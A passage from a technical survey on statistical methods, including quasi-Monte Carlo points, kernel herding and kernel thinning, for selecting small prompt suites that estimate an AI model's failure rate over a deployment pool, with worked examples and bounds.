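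Sharp boundaries can also make the variation infinite, which makes the Koksma–Hlawka bound useless. Suppose the model always fails on one side of a line across the unit square and never on the other. The double integral in V(f) can be approximated by dividing the square into k × k cells, adding f at two opposite corners of each cell, subtracting f at the other two, and summing the absolute results. If the line is diagonal, about k cells contribute 1 each, so the total grows without limit as the cells shrink. If the line is parallel to an axis, the corner values cancel and the variation stays finite, but there is no reason to expect the boundary between refusal and compliance to be parallel to an embedding's axes.

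A smooth failure function would avoid this, but the responses would still be random. If every prompt in the invented pool failed at exactly its group's rate, even a perfect point set with one response per prompt would do no better than proportional allocation.

### What scrambling adds

Fixed points provide no estimate of their own error, and they can be biased. Scrambling corrects both problems. A coin toss decides whether to swap the two halves of the cube along one axis, then a separate toss within each half decides whether to swap its two quarters, and so on to finer divisions. The same procedure applies along every axis. Each point is then equally likely to land anywhere in the cube, which makes the estimate unbiased, while the set as a whole keeps its balance.

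To estimate the error, the developer scrambles the same points several times independently and compares the averages. For example, 1,024 tests could be split into eight scrambled sets of 128. In simulations that Owen reports, the usual 95% intervals based on Student's t had clearly less than 95% coverage in only three of 2,400 cases, all with five scramblings. However, smaller sets are less evenly spread, so splitting the tests to estimate the error makes the overall average somewhat less accurate.

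Scrambling also requires only that the function have finite variance, so the function can have a sharp boundary. The variance of the estimate then eventually falls faster than 1/n, and for sufficiently smooth functions it falls almost as fast as 1/n³. The variance is never more than a fixed multiple of the variance from random sampling, although for Sobol' points that multiple can grow exponentially with the dimension.

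The practical gains vary widely from function to function. Owen compared ten scrambled sets of 1,024 Sobol' points with the same total number of random points on five engineering formulas with six to ten inputs. The variance fell by a factor of 3.4 for a robot arm and about two million for an electronic circuit. Owen says it can be hard to predict which functions will benefit, and that people usually find out by running a few scrambled sets.

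For even spacing to help much, failures have to sit close together, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the pool lies along a line and its failures fill one unbroken stretch, 0.47% of the line's length. A thousand evenly spaced points with a random starting position would hit that stretch four or five times. The estimated failure rate would then have a standard error of 0.046 percentage points, compared with 0.216 for a random subset of the same size. If the same failures were scattered irregularly over thousands of tiny stretches, even spacing would help very little.

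### Ranked embedding coordinates

Prompts don't naturally correspond to points in a unit cube, so a developer needs a function that turns evenly spread points into prompts. The suite represents the deployment only if the same function would turn uniform random points into prompts that follow the deployment distribution.

In one approach, the developer reduces the pool's embeddings to a few coordinates, for instance by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest spread. The developer then replaces each coordinate's values with their ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that each coordinate is uniformly distributed. Finally, the developer generates Sobol' points and selects the pool prompt nearest to each.

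A suite built this way represents a distribution in which the coordinates are independent, which may be very different from the pool. Suppose the two coordinates are length and technicality, and the middle half of the pool by length is all technical, while the shortest and longest quarters are all casual. Half of the Sobol' points will land in regions that contain no prompts, such as the region of short technical prompts. The nearest-prompt rule then fills half the suite with whichever prompts lie closest to those empty regions. Principal component analysis doesn't prevent this, because it removes only linear correlation, and here length and technicality have none.

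One repair is to weight each chosen prompt by the share of the pool that lies closer to it than to any other chosen prompt. Another is to divide the pool into 32 equal groups by the first coordinate, divide each of those into 32 by the second, and draw one prompt at random from each of the 1,024 cells. Every prompt then has practically the same chance of selection, so the suite represents the pool. This second method is ordinary stratified sampling with proportional allocation, so its gains are equally modest when failures are rare.

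Owen also describes the Hilbert curve, a path that winds through a region so that places close together on the path are also close in space. Researchers use it to sort simulated particles. A developer could sort a million prompts along such a curve and take every thousandth, from a random start, which again gives every prompt an equal chance of being chosen.

The closest formal treatment of choosing from a pool is *Star Discrepancy Subset Selection* (2021), which looks for the subset of a given point set with the smallest star discrepancy, in low dimensions. A faster approximate method in *Heuristic Approaches to Obtain Low-Discrepancy Point Sets via Subset Selection* (2023) found point sets with 8 to 30% lower discrepancy than Sobol' points. Taking the best of many random subsets did not work well. Both methods are designed to produce a uniform distribution over the cube, so applying them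 to raw prompt coordinates would favor even coverage over the pool's actual pattern of use.

### Template parameters

A developer can also generate the prompts from templates and spread the points over the template parameters, such as topic, language and persona. The cube is then easy to build, because each parameter is a coordinate.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) studied investment advice using 1,000 client profiles generated by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each attribute's range into equal intervals, puts one profile in each, and randomly combines the values across attributes. They gave the profiles to GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models, then fitted simpler models to predict the recommended portfolios. Across most models, the client's self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight.

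The design kept the correlations between age, income and savings below 0.07, which made it possible to separate their effects. Real clients' savings tend to rise with age and income, so these profiles form an artificial population. Averaging over them is appropriate for finding out what drives the advice, but not for estimating how often real clients receive bad advice. The dominance of one input is also the pattern that low effective dimension would produce, though here it appears in portfolio choices rather than failures.

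Simulated users can be spread in a similar way. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to improve programs that write descriptions of varied people. One of the three starting programs chose positions along each trait with quasi-random points, and most of the best final programs used that scheme. In tests of two invented products, 25 personas from the best program uncovered 77% and 79% of a pooled list of problems. Personas drawn at random from a dataset based on US demographics uncovered 71% and 54%. Personas from a starting program that a language model had rewritten once to increase diversity uncovered 74% in both tests. The search changed several things at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of the quasi-random points.

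Paglieri and colleagues aim for personas that cover the range of possible people instead of matching how common each kind is. This helps to find problems, but the share of these personas that meet a problem is not a failure rate for the deployment. They note that one can later resample a broad population to match a target distribution, which requires knowing how common each combination of traits is.

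To represent the deployment from the start, the developer can give each topic an interval whose length equals its share of traffic. In the invented pool, values below 0.9 would mean everyday prompts, values from 0.9 to 0.99 advice, and the rest dangerous topics. A set of 1,024 scrambled Sobol' points always has ten or eleven points in the last interval, whereas random draws often put seven or fourteen there. Each topic should then have its own language intervals, sized by how often people use each language for that topic.

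Jumps between topics are parallel to an axis, so they do little harm. Ho, Owen and Pan (2025), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable*, also show that small categories should get more than their proportional share of points if the error falls faster than it would with random sampling. If the variance within each category falls as n^(−ρ), with the same constant in each, the best number of points is proportional to the category's share to the power 2/(ρ + 1). For ρ = 2, the invented pool's 900, 90 and 10 prompts become about 790, 170 and 39, and the results are weighted to restore the original shares. With one random response per prompt, however, the variance due to the responses falls only as 1/n (ρ = 1).

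Other studies draw the combinations at random. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of needless refusals, randomly sampled combinations of templates and personas because testing them all would have been too expensive. However a developer chooses the parameters, the suite represents filled-in templates, and real users may word the same requests quite differently.

### Arithmetic coding

The remaining approach uses a user simulator, a language model that writes what a user might type, to turn a single number between 0 and 1 into a whole prompt. Suppose the simulator's first word is "How" with probability 0.5, "Write" with probability 0.3 and "Why" with probability 0.2. These probabilities divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of those lengths. The number 0.62 falls between 0.5 and 0.8, so the first word is "Write". Its position within that interval is (0.62 − 0.5)/0.3 = 0.4, which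 then selects the second word in the same way. The procedure continues until the prompt ends.

So every possible prompt has its own interval, whose length is the probability that the simulator generates it. A uniform random number gives an exact draw from the simulator. Evenly spaced numbers with one shared random shift also each give an exact draw, but together they cover the simulator's distribution more evenly than independent draws do. With four such numbers, exactly two prompts begin with "How", while four independent draws would all begin with it one time in sixteen.

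The generated prompts represent the simulator's distribution, and generating more of them doesn't remove any difference between that distribution and real users' prompts. The even coverage also applies mainly to the opening words. If each word had eight equally likely successors, 1,000 numbers would be spread over all 512 three-word openings, and almost everything after that would be left to chance. A prompt that begins "How do I open a" could be about a bank account or someone else's front door. If the simulator wrote a topic label first, the prompts would be spread evenly over topics, which is more useful.

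### Arithmetic sampling and QuasiMoTTo

Researchers have used this technique to spread out a model's responses to a given prompt, not to choose test prompts. Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues introduced this use in *Arithmetic Sampling* (2023, first released in 2022). They estimated the average quality of a small model's translations and summaries for 100 texts, repeating each estimate 100 times. With about 16 samples, the standard deviation of the estimates was half that of independent sampling, which would need four times as many samples to match it.

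Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, applied the method to majority votes over 40 answers to each school mathematics problem. Accuracy rose for two older open models, by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma-7B and 3.25 for Llama-2-7B. They left the vocabulary in random order, so neighbouring intervals could hold unrelated words. They suggested that ordering words by meaning might spread the answers better.

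*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of spreading the numbers: an evenly spaced lattice with a random shift, one random number in each of k equal intervals, and Sobol' points with a separate coordinate for every token. The tests used models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, sudoku and visual patterns, and measured how often at least one of k attempts was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If each attempt remains an exact draw from the model, no method can raise this probability above kp or 1, whichever is smaller. For p = 1/k and large k, independent attempts reach about 63%, and the maximum is 100%.

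The lattice came close to that ceiling and matched independent sampling with 25 to 47% fewer attempts. If all the correct answers lie in one interval of length p, points spaced 1/k apart reach the ceiling exactly. The token-level Sobol' points helped less because they spread the choices at each position but don't directly spread whole answers. In reinforcement learning on mazes and sudoku, models reached the same accuracy in half as many training steps, because there were fewer groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and such groups provide no training signal. The outputs in these experiments were short, and Li and colleagues say that longer reasoning would require a way to recognize answers that differ only in wording.

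A developer could use the same samplers when testing a suite to reduce the noise from sampling several responses to each prompt. The benefit is small for rare failures. If a prompt fails 2% of the time and its failures occupy a single interval, ten evenly spaced responses lower the variance of its measured failure rate by only 18% compared with ten independent ones.

### Selecting logged prompts

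No published study appears to have chosen logged prompts with quasi-Monte Carlo points and compared the result with a random subset. The nearest work either generates new inputs, as Paglieri and colleagues do, or selects from a pool by other means. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) used embeddings to reduce a pool of simulated customers. It compared random selection with a rule that repeatedly picks the customer farthest from those already chosen, and with kernel herding, which adds customers one at a time to reduce the MMD. In tests of which marketing message would attract more clicks, 100 customers were enough to match the full pool. Random selection gave strong results, and the main advantage of the other two methods was less variable results.

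## Kernel herding and kernel thinning, 2009 to 2022

Kernel methods choose prompts directly from the pool to keep the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between suite and pool small. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods fill a unit cube evenly, so a developer has to map the logged prompts into the cube first.

Max Welling introduced herding in 2009 for data described by a finite list of features, which for prompts might be length and language. The algorithm keeps a running total of how far the suite lags behind the pool on each feature, and always adds the item that best makes up the shortfall. *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (Chen, Welling and Smola, 2012; first presented in 2010) replaced the list with a kernel. Using the squared-exponential kernel amounts to using an infinite list of features.

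### The herding rule

Suppose the suite already holds t prompts. Herding gives each prompt x in the pool the score

(average similarity of x to the pool) − (sum of the similarities of x to the t chosen prompts) / (t + 1)

and adds the prompt with the highest score. The first term favours prompts from crowded parts of the pool, and the second penalizes prompts close to those already chosen. If every prompt has the same similarity to itself, as with the squared-exponential kernel, the winner is the single addition that leaves the lowest MMD.

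A pool of five prompts is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose their embeddings are the single numbers 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 3.5, and the similarity of two prompts is exp(−distance²), the squared-exponential kernel with a bandwidth of 1.

| Prompt | Score for first pick | Score for second pick | Score for third pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.429 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | **0.512** | 0.012 | **0.178** |
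| 1 | 0.433 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.360 | **0.359** | 0.026 |
| 3.5 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.097 |

The first pick is 0.5, the middle of the larger cluster. Its similarity is 1 to itself, 0.779 to each neighbour and almost zero to the other two prompts, for an average of 0.512 across all the prompts. For the second pick, herding subtracts half of each prompt's similarity to 0.5 from that prompt's average. The scores in the left-hand cluster drop sharply, and 3 narrowly beats 3.5. The third pick is 0.5 again, because the original rule allows repeats, which give a prompt extra weight. A developer who forbids repeats would get 0 instead.

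The suite of 0.5 and 3 has an MMD of 0.218, the lowest of the ten possible pairs, compared with a root-mean-square MMD of 0.467 for a random pair. Herding doesn't always find the best suite of a given size, as Chen and colleagues point out, because it never revises an earlier choice. But it puts the prompts in a useful order, so a developer who runs out of money after 600 tests still has a sensible suite of 600.

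### How fast the error falls

Chen and colleagues claimed that the MMD of a herded suite of n prompts falls as 1/n, while the MMD of a random subset falls as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, a thousand herded prompts would then be as good as a million random ones.

The argument treats each prompt as a point in the kernel's function space, and the pool's average as another point, μ. After n picks, the shortfall is n times μ minus the sum of the chosen points. If the shortfall stays below a fixed size however many prompts herding picks, the average error, which is the shortfall divided by n, falls as 1/n. The shortfall stays bounded if, in every direction, some prompt lies at least a fixed distance d further than μ. This means the convex hull of the prompts (the set of all their weighted averages) contains a ball of radius d around μ.

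Chen and colleagues thought this condition easy to meet. Bach, Lacoste-Julien and Obozinski (2012), in *On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms*, showed that for the most common kernels it never holds. They recognized herding as a conditional-gradient method, also called Frank–Wolfe, which is a standard way of minimizing a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ and the set is the convex hull. Each step finds the corner of the hull that lies furthest in the direction of steepest descent and moves a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards it. With these step sizes, the current position is always the plain average of the corners visited, which is exactly what herding computes. Known results for the method then give two bounds, where R is the diameter of the hull:

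MMD ≤ 2R² / (d·n), if the hull contains a ball of radius d around μ

MMD ≤ √8 · R / √n, in any case

The second bound falls no faster than the error of random sampling, and it is the only one available for a continuous kernel with an infinite-dimensional function space, such as the squared-exponential or Matérn kernel, on a closed and bounded region. A positive d would require the hull to extend that distance in infinitely many perpendicular directions. But the squares of a prompt's coordinates in those directions have a finite sum, so all but finitely many of the coordinates are close to zero. The hull is therefore arbitrarily thin in some directions, and d is zero.

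The fast rate can apply to a real pool because the pool is finite. *Sequential Kernel Herding* (2015) notes that the hull of a finite pool has finitely many dimensions, but that the radius of the ball may shrink exponentially as the pool grows. Even much slower shrinkage makes the bound useless. With a squared-exponential kernel and N distinct embeddings, μ lies within R/N of the nearest face of the hull, so the fast bound is at least 2RN/n. Since the MMD can never exceed R, the bound is uninformative until the suite has more than twice as many prompts as the pool.

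Later theory has not closed the gap between the 1/√n and 1/n rates in general. *Sparse solutions of the kernel herding algorithm by improved gradient approximation* (2021) still gives 1/√n as the only guaranteed rate in infinite dimensions. *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) constructs a continuous kernel and a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 for which herding provably does not achieve the 1/n rate.

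Herding often does much better than its guarantee. In one experiment by Bach and colleagues with a uniform distribution on an interval, its error fell as fast as that of a Sobol' sequence, which is known to be optimal there. They could not explain this, but *Acceleration of Frank-Wolfe Algorithms with Open-Loop Step-Sizes* (2022) explained it for that setting. Chen and colleagues also measured rates close to 1/n for four test functions in five dimensions. These results are only mildly encouraging for prompts, because sentence embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

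A developer can check a finished suite without knowing a convergence rate by comparing its MMD with that of a few random subsets. Theorems about rates are mainly useful for deciding in advance how many prompts to include.

A low MMD to the pool also has limited value. When Chen and colleagues herded from 100,000 random points, the error relative to those points kept falling as the suite grew, but the error relative to the distribution the points came from levelled off at the points' own error.

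Other greedy methods have similar gaps in their theory. MMD-critic, which PACE uses to select tests for neural networks, has a bound on the squared MMD that includes a fixed fraction of the pool's average similarity. Because of this term, the bound usually doesn't shrink to zero as the suite grows.

### Optimal weights

Herding weights every pick equally, although the chosen prompts rarely stand for equal shares of the pool. Huszár and Duvenaud obtain better weights from Bayesian quadrature, which treats the unknown function as a random draw from a Gaussian process and computes its expected average given the observed values. Let z list each chosen prompt's average similarity to the pool, and let K be the table of similarities among the chosen prompts. The weights are

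w = K⁻¹z

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of wᵢf(xᵢ). A prompt tends to get a large weight if it resembles much of the pool and few of the other chosen prompts. No other weights on the same prompts give a lower MMD. In an illustration by Huszár and Duvenaud, eight points chosen and weighted in this way had the same MMD as 20 herded points with equal weights.

The table shows how three ways of weighting the suite of 0.5 and 3 affect a failure rate in the example with a pool of five prompts.

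| Weights on 0.5 and 3 | MMD | Estimate if only 3 and 3.5 fail (true rate 40%) | Estimate if every prompt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.218 | 50% | 100% |
| Best weights summing to one: 0.576 and 0.424 | 0.189 | 42% | 100% |
| Bayesian quadrature: 0.511 and 0.359 | 0.165 | 36% | 87% |

The best weights that sum to one are close to the clusters' true shares of 60% and 40%. The Bayesian quadrature weights sum to only 0.87, because the Gaussian process has a mean of zero and pulls the estimate towards zero wherever the suite provides little information. This lowers the worst-case error but is awkward for a safety test, since the reported failure rate would be 87% for a model that failed on every prompt.

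The weights can also be negative, and they need not sum to one. In a 100-point example by Huszár and Duvenaud, several weights were negative and the total was 0.93. A failure on a prompt with a negative weight would lower the reported failure rate, which a developer would find hard to defend. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one is safer, though it makes the MMD slightly higher.

Bach and colleagues added a step of this kind to most of the selection methods they compared, and it always improved the result substantially. Randomly chosen points with optimized weights sometimes beat herded points without them, so a developer who already has results from a random subset could reweight them before building a new suite. However, unequal weights amplify the effect of randomness in the model's responses. With one response per prompt, that randomness adds Σ wᵢ²f(xᵢ)(1 − f(xᵢ)) to the variance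 of the estimate, so a chance failure on a heavily weighted prompt moves the estimate a long way.

*Convex-Geometric Error Bounds for Positive-Weight Kernel Quadrature* (2026) shows that T steps of Frank–Wolfe on a fixed pool give non-negative weights whose squared MMD is within 16κ²/(T + 2) of the lowest value any such weights could achieve. Here κ² is the largest similarity of a prompt to itself. If κ is 1 and the target is the pool itself, 1,000 steps guarantee an MMD of at most 0.126, while a random subset of 1,000 prompts typically has an MMD of about 0.03.

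### Kernel thinning

*Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) still lists herding among the methods that perform well but have no guarantee of beating random selection. Dwivedi and Mackey introduced a method with such a guarantee in *Kernel Thinning* (2021). It repeatedly cuts the pool in half, keeping the two halves as similar as possible each time, rather than building a suite up from nothing.

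The algorithm takes the prompts in pairs and sends one member of each pair to each half. A biased coin decides which goes where. Let α measure how closely the difference between the two prompts matches the imbalance that has built up between the halves. The assignment that would add to a positive α has probability

½(1 − α/a)

where the threshold a is high enough that α almost never exceeds it. The algorithm therefore tends to correct imbalances without doing so rigidly.

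Suppose the first pair consists of a recipe request and a tax question. There is no imbalance yet, so the coin is fair, and the recipe request might go to the first half. The second pair is also a recipe request and a tax question, each with a similarity of 0.9 to its counterpart in the first pair and 0 to the other kind. In a run that reduces about a million prompts to a thousand, the second recipe request would then have about a 43% chance of joining the first. As one half gets further ahead in recipe requests, the next one becomes more likely to go to the other half, and this is practically certain once the lead reaches about two dozen.

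The biased coins keep the imbalance at a size that depends only on the logarithm of the pool's size, whereas with fair coins it would grow with the square root of the number of pairs. Dividing the imbalance by the number of prompts in each half gives an error of roughly 1/n instead of 1/√n. The errors add up over repeated halvings, but the last round contributes the most because each round has half as many prompts as the one before.

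After r rounds there are 2ʳ candidate suites. A second stage, called swapping, adds a baseline such as a random subset to the candidates and keeps the one with the lowest MMD to the pool. It then replaces each prompt in that suite, one at a time, with the pool prompt that lowers the MMD most. The final suite therefore can't have a higher MMD than the baseline.

The halving stage gives each prompt an even chance of landing in either half, because the first coin is fair and reversing every assignment gives an equally likely outcome. A candidate fixed in advance is therefore a probability sample in which every prompt has the same chance of selection, and its average failure probability is unbiased for any failure function, smooth or not. Dwivedi and Mackey don't emphasize this advantage. Herding lacks it and resembles the purposive selection that Neyman criticized, since its accuracy depends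 entirely on the kernel. Swapping also loses this advantage, but it lowers the MMD.

### The theorem and an example

The theorem for kernel thinning requires a square-root kernel k_rt, from which one can recover the original kernel by the formula

k(x, y) = ∫ k_rt(x, z) k_rt(y, z) dz

The halving stage uses k_rt, which must be bounded and can't have infinitely steep slopes. For a squared-exponential kernel it is another squared-exponential kernel, narrower by a factor of √2. The pool's order and the algorithm's settings must not depend on the coin tosses, and the pool's size must be divisible by 2ʳ. Then, with high probability, a suite of n prompts with d-dimensional embeddings satisfies

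MMD ≤ (‖k_rt‖∞ / n) · [2 + c_d · ρ^(d/2) · M]

Here ‖k_rt‖∞ is the largest value of k_rt, and c_d is a constant that depends on the dimension. The radius ρ covers both the pool and the distance over which k_rt is more than negligible. The factor M grows with the square root of d and with logarithms of the pool's size. If the pool is bounded and k_rt is exactly zero beyond some distance, then for a pool of N prompts and a suite of √N, the bound is of order

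√(ln N) / √N

Ten halvings reduce a pool of 1,048,576 prompts to 1,024. The square root of ln N is about 3.7, so the MMD is of order 3.7/1,024, or 0.004, ignoring constants. A random subset of the same size has an MMD of order 1/√1,024, or 0.03. A random subset would need about 75,600 prompts to match the lower MMD.

This comparison is the most favourable one for kernel thinning. The squared-exponential kernel never reaches zero, and for a bounded pool its rate has an extra factor that grows with the dimension. Again ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.022 in two dimensions and 0.042 in three, where it is already worse than for a random subset. Including the constants weakens the bound further, because M begins with a factor of 37. With everything included, the bound for 1,024 prompts in two or more dimensions is larger than any value the MMD of a standard kernel can take. The theorem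 shows how the error shrinks as pools and suites grow, but gives no useful guarantee for a suite of this size.

No other method could do much better in the worst case. Dwivedi and Mackey cite a result by Phillips and Tai for a broad family of kernels, including the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. For any method that chooses √N points, there is a pool for which the MMD is at least of order √d/√N or N^(−1/4), whichever is smaller. With 384-dimensional embeddings and the pool above, this bound is about 0.019, compared with 0.031 for a random subset. With 1,024 dimensions or more, the worst-case advantage over a random subset disappears. Real pools may be much easier than the worst case, but we can't tell from the embedding dimension alone.

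### A guarantee for one failure function

The MMD bound covers every function of norm at most one simultaneously, which is more than a developer with a single model to test needs. Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Generalized Kernel Thinning*, proved a sharper result for one fixed function. They ran the halving stage with the original kernel in place of its square root. For any kernel, any pool and any fixed f in the kernel's class, the suite satisfies

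|S(f) − P(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ · σ · √(2 ln(2/δ′))

σ = (2/√3) · (1/n) · √(κ² · ln(6r / (2ʳδ*)))

with high probability. Here S(f) and P(f) are the averages of f over the suite and the pool, ‖f‖ is the kernel norm of f, and κ² is again the largest similarity of a prompt to itself. The small probabilities δ′ and δ* set the confidence level. The dimension of the embedding doesn't appear in the formula, though it may still affect the norm. The result applies to a suite taken directly from the halving stage, so a developer who wants this guarantee has to do without swapping.

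For the pool of 1,048,576 prompts and the suite of 1,024, with self-similarity 1 and 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.0125 times the norm of f. This bound includes all constants, so unlike the previous theorem it can give a usable margin. *Express Language Modeling*, a 2026 paper that applies thinning inside language models, gives a common scale for comparing random sampling and halving. On that scale, a random subset of n prompts has an error constant of 1/√n, or 0.031 for 1,024 prompts. Halving has a constant of σ, or 0.0042, about seven times smaller.

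How much this gain improves the estimate of the failure rate depends on where the failures are. In the invented pool from the first section, with the crude kernel that only recognizes the three groups, the guarantee allows each group's count in the suite to vary with a standard deviation of up to 4.3 prompts. In a random subset, the standard deviation for everyday prompts is 9.6, so the guarantee improves on it. For dangerous-topic prompts, of which there are only about ten, it is 3.2, so the guarantee doesn't help. Halving may do better than its bound, but proportional stratified sampling keeps every count within one prompt of its proportional share.

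The norm causes a further problem because, for a kernel with self-similarity 1, a function's norm is at least as large as its highest value. If one prompt in the pool makes the model fail every time, the norm is at least 1 and the margin is at least 1.25 percentage points, more than twice the invented pool's failure rate of 0.47%. When one of two near-identical prompts always fails and the other never does, the norm of 7.1 from the first section raises the margin to about 9 points. Whether real failure functions are smooth enough to avoid margins this wide has to be tested empirically.

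Dwivedi and Mackey also give a guarantee for functions outside the kernel's class. If the developer adds a term to the kernel that treats every prompt as slightly different from all others, the error for any bounded function falls at nearly the same rate as for random sampling. The guarantee is useful for very large suites but too loose for a thousand prompts. For the suite of 1,024, the formula gives a margin of 70 percentage points, compared with 4.2 from Hoeffding's inequality for a random subset.

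Their experimental results look much better than the guarantees. For points drawn from a normal distribution in up to 100 dimensions, thinning gave a lower MMD than random selection with as few as four points, and more accurate averages even for some functions outside the class. But they widened the kernel as the dimension grew, to keep the similarity of two typical points at about 0.6. A kernel this wide detects only broad differences. A developer would probably need a much narrower kernel to distinguish a harmless request from a similar harmful one, and the results don't show how thinning performs with one.

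### Rough kernels, high dimensions and large pools

A rougher kernel allows for failure functions that change more abruptly, but the original theorem requires the kernel to have a square root, and some rough kernels have none. Dwivedi and Mackey therefore propose a variant, kernel thinning+, which halves the pool using the sum of the original kernel and a still rougher one. It has a proven advantage over random selection for every kernel they consider, including the Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/σ), but the size of the advantage depends on the dimension. In their two-dimensional experiment with the Laplace kernel, the MMD of a suite of √N prompts fell about as N^(−0.36), compared with N^(−0.25) for a random subset. In 384 dimensions, the guaranteed rate is at best about N^(−0.2507).

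Determinantal point processes, which generate random subsets in which similar items seldom appear together, also lose most of their advantage over random sampling in high dimensions. *State-of-art minibatches via novel DPP kernels* (2026) weights each chosen item by the inverse of its selection probability, so the estimate is unbiased. The method requires a limit on how much the function can change over a distance, but the function need not have derivatives. If the change is at most proportional to the distance, the expected squared error for a suite of n items in d dimensions falls as n^(−1 − 2/d). Ignoring constants, the squared error for a suite of 1,000 is a thousandth of that of random sampling in two dimensions, a quarter in ten, and 96% in 384.

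The nominal dimension may overstate the problem, since prompts may vary mainly in a few ways. Carrell, Gong and colleagues (2025) proved guarantees in *Low-Rank Thinning* that hold for any distribution and any kernel. These guarantees depend on the approximate rank of the similarity table, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce it. A developer can estimate this rank for an actual pool of prompts before choosing a method. A narrower kernel is more sensitive to small differences but usually raises the rank, which weakens the guarantee. *Bilateral Distribution Compression* (2025) reduces the number of both points and dimensions, which helps only if the discarded dimensions have little to do with failures.

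For a pool of N examples, kernel thinning evaluates the kernel on the order of N² times, or about a trillion times for the pool of 1,048,576. The Compress++ algorithm from *Distribution Compression in Near-linear Time* (2021) reduces the running time to the order of N(log N)² by compressing parts of the pool separately before merging them, but it raises the error constant by a factor of at most √2.

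### Compressing a biased pool

All these methods reproduce the pool, including whatever is wrong with it. Li, Dwivedi and Mackey (2024), in *Debiased Distribution Compression*, consider a pool drawn from one distribution when the target is another, as when a developer has last year's logs and wants a suite for next year's traffic. Their method needs a kernel whose average under the target is known. From any kernel k, one can construct a version whose average is zero:

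k′(x, y) = k(x, y) − m(x) − m(y) + c

Here m(x) is the average similarity of x to the target distribution, and c is the average similarity of two draws from the target. With this kernel, the squared MMD between a suite and the target is the average of k′ over all pairs of prompts in the suite, including each prompt paired with itself. The developer can therefore measure the suite's distance from the target without having a pool of prompts drawn from it.

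The algorithm, Stein kernel thinning, first picks N prompts greedily, allowing repeats, to match the target as closely as possible. It then uses kernel thinning to reduce these to √N. For smooth kernels and well-behaved pools, the resulting MMD exceeds that of the best reweighting of the pool by order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. The greedy step alone would need about N prompts to guarantee this.

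The method comes from Bayesian statistics, where researchers know a formula for the target's density up to a constant and can use it to build a suitable kernel. Nobody has such a formula for future prompts. A developer could instead estimate m(x) from a sample of recent traffic, but the sample's error would limit the accuracy of the result. With 10,000 recent prompts, that error would typically be an MMD of about 0.01. The developer could also draw the suite directly from the recent sample, so the method is worthwhile mainly when the older pool has some advantage, such as existing human judgements or permission to use the prompts.

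Reweighting cannot add kinds of prompts that the pool lacks. Li and colleagues guarantee that reweighting makes a biased pool as good as a direct sample only if no kind of prompt is too much more common in the target than in the pool. If users have begun to upload images but the old logs contain only text, the method will select the text prompts most similar to the new traffic, and the suite will contain no images.

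### Herding as a way to choose training data

Wen and Mou (2026), in *ICLHerd*, use herding to choose language-model training examples that resemble a small set of examples of a desired skill. They selected 10,000 examples from a pool of about 5.8 million for each of five tasks, including school mathematics and multilingual question answering, and fine-tuned three small Qwen3 models on them.

| Selection method | Average score, 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
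|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| LESS (similarity of gradients) | 26.7 | 32.3 | 37.7 |
| RDS+ (similarity of hidden states) | 32.8 | 31.3 | 40.2 |
| ICLHerd | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.9 |

ICLHerd beat RDS+, the strongest rival, in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. These scores measure how useful the chosen examples are for training, not how accurately they would estimate a failure rate. Wen and Mou also tune the strength of the penalty for similarity to earlier picks, so the rule may no longer minimize the MMD. Some of the gain comes from something other than this penalty. With the penalty switched off, the method still scored 58.8 on mathematics and 60.8 on multilingual questions at the best kernel widths, compared with 59.1 and 60.6 for the full method.

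The choice of kernel made a larger difference. On the same two tasks, the average score was 52.6 with plain cosine similarity, 59.9 with a kernel that grows exponentially with cosine similarity, and 59.5 with a squared-exponential kernel. A wide kernel worked best for multilingual questions, and one of intermediate width worked best for mathematics. Wen and Mou could tune these settings because they had a score to optimize. A developer choosing a test suite for a new model has no such score until the tests are done, and would have to rely on results from earlier models.

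## Small test sets for deployed neural networks, 2019 to 2026

Theorists of kernel methods proved bounds but tested them mostly on simple distributions. From 2019, software-testing researchers instead took trained neural networks, mostly image classifiers, and measured how closely a small suite could reproduce a network's accuracy on a whole pool. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that buys a network, trained abroad, to tell benign scans from malignant ones. The hospital can collect many scans from its own patients, but labelling one as benign or malignant may take a biopsy. Testing a trained network on data from the setting where it will be used is called operational testing, a term from the usage-based testing of ordinary software.

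In the experiments, the researchers had labels for the whole pool but hid them from the selection method, so they could compute its exact error. The networks always give the same output for a given input, so the failure function is either 0 or 1.

### Stratifying by confidence

A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any possible answer. Confident answers are usually right, so confidence seems a natural basis for strata. After pilot experiments, Li and colleagues put the most confident 80% of the pool in one stratum, the next 10% in a second and the least confident 10% in a third. They drew 20%, 40% and 40% of the suite from these strata, in the spirit of Neyman's advice to test more where outcomes vary more.

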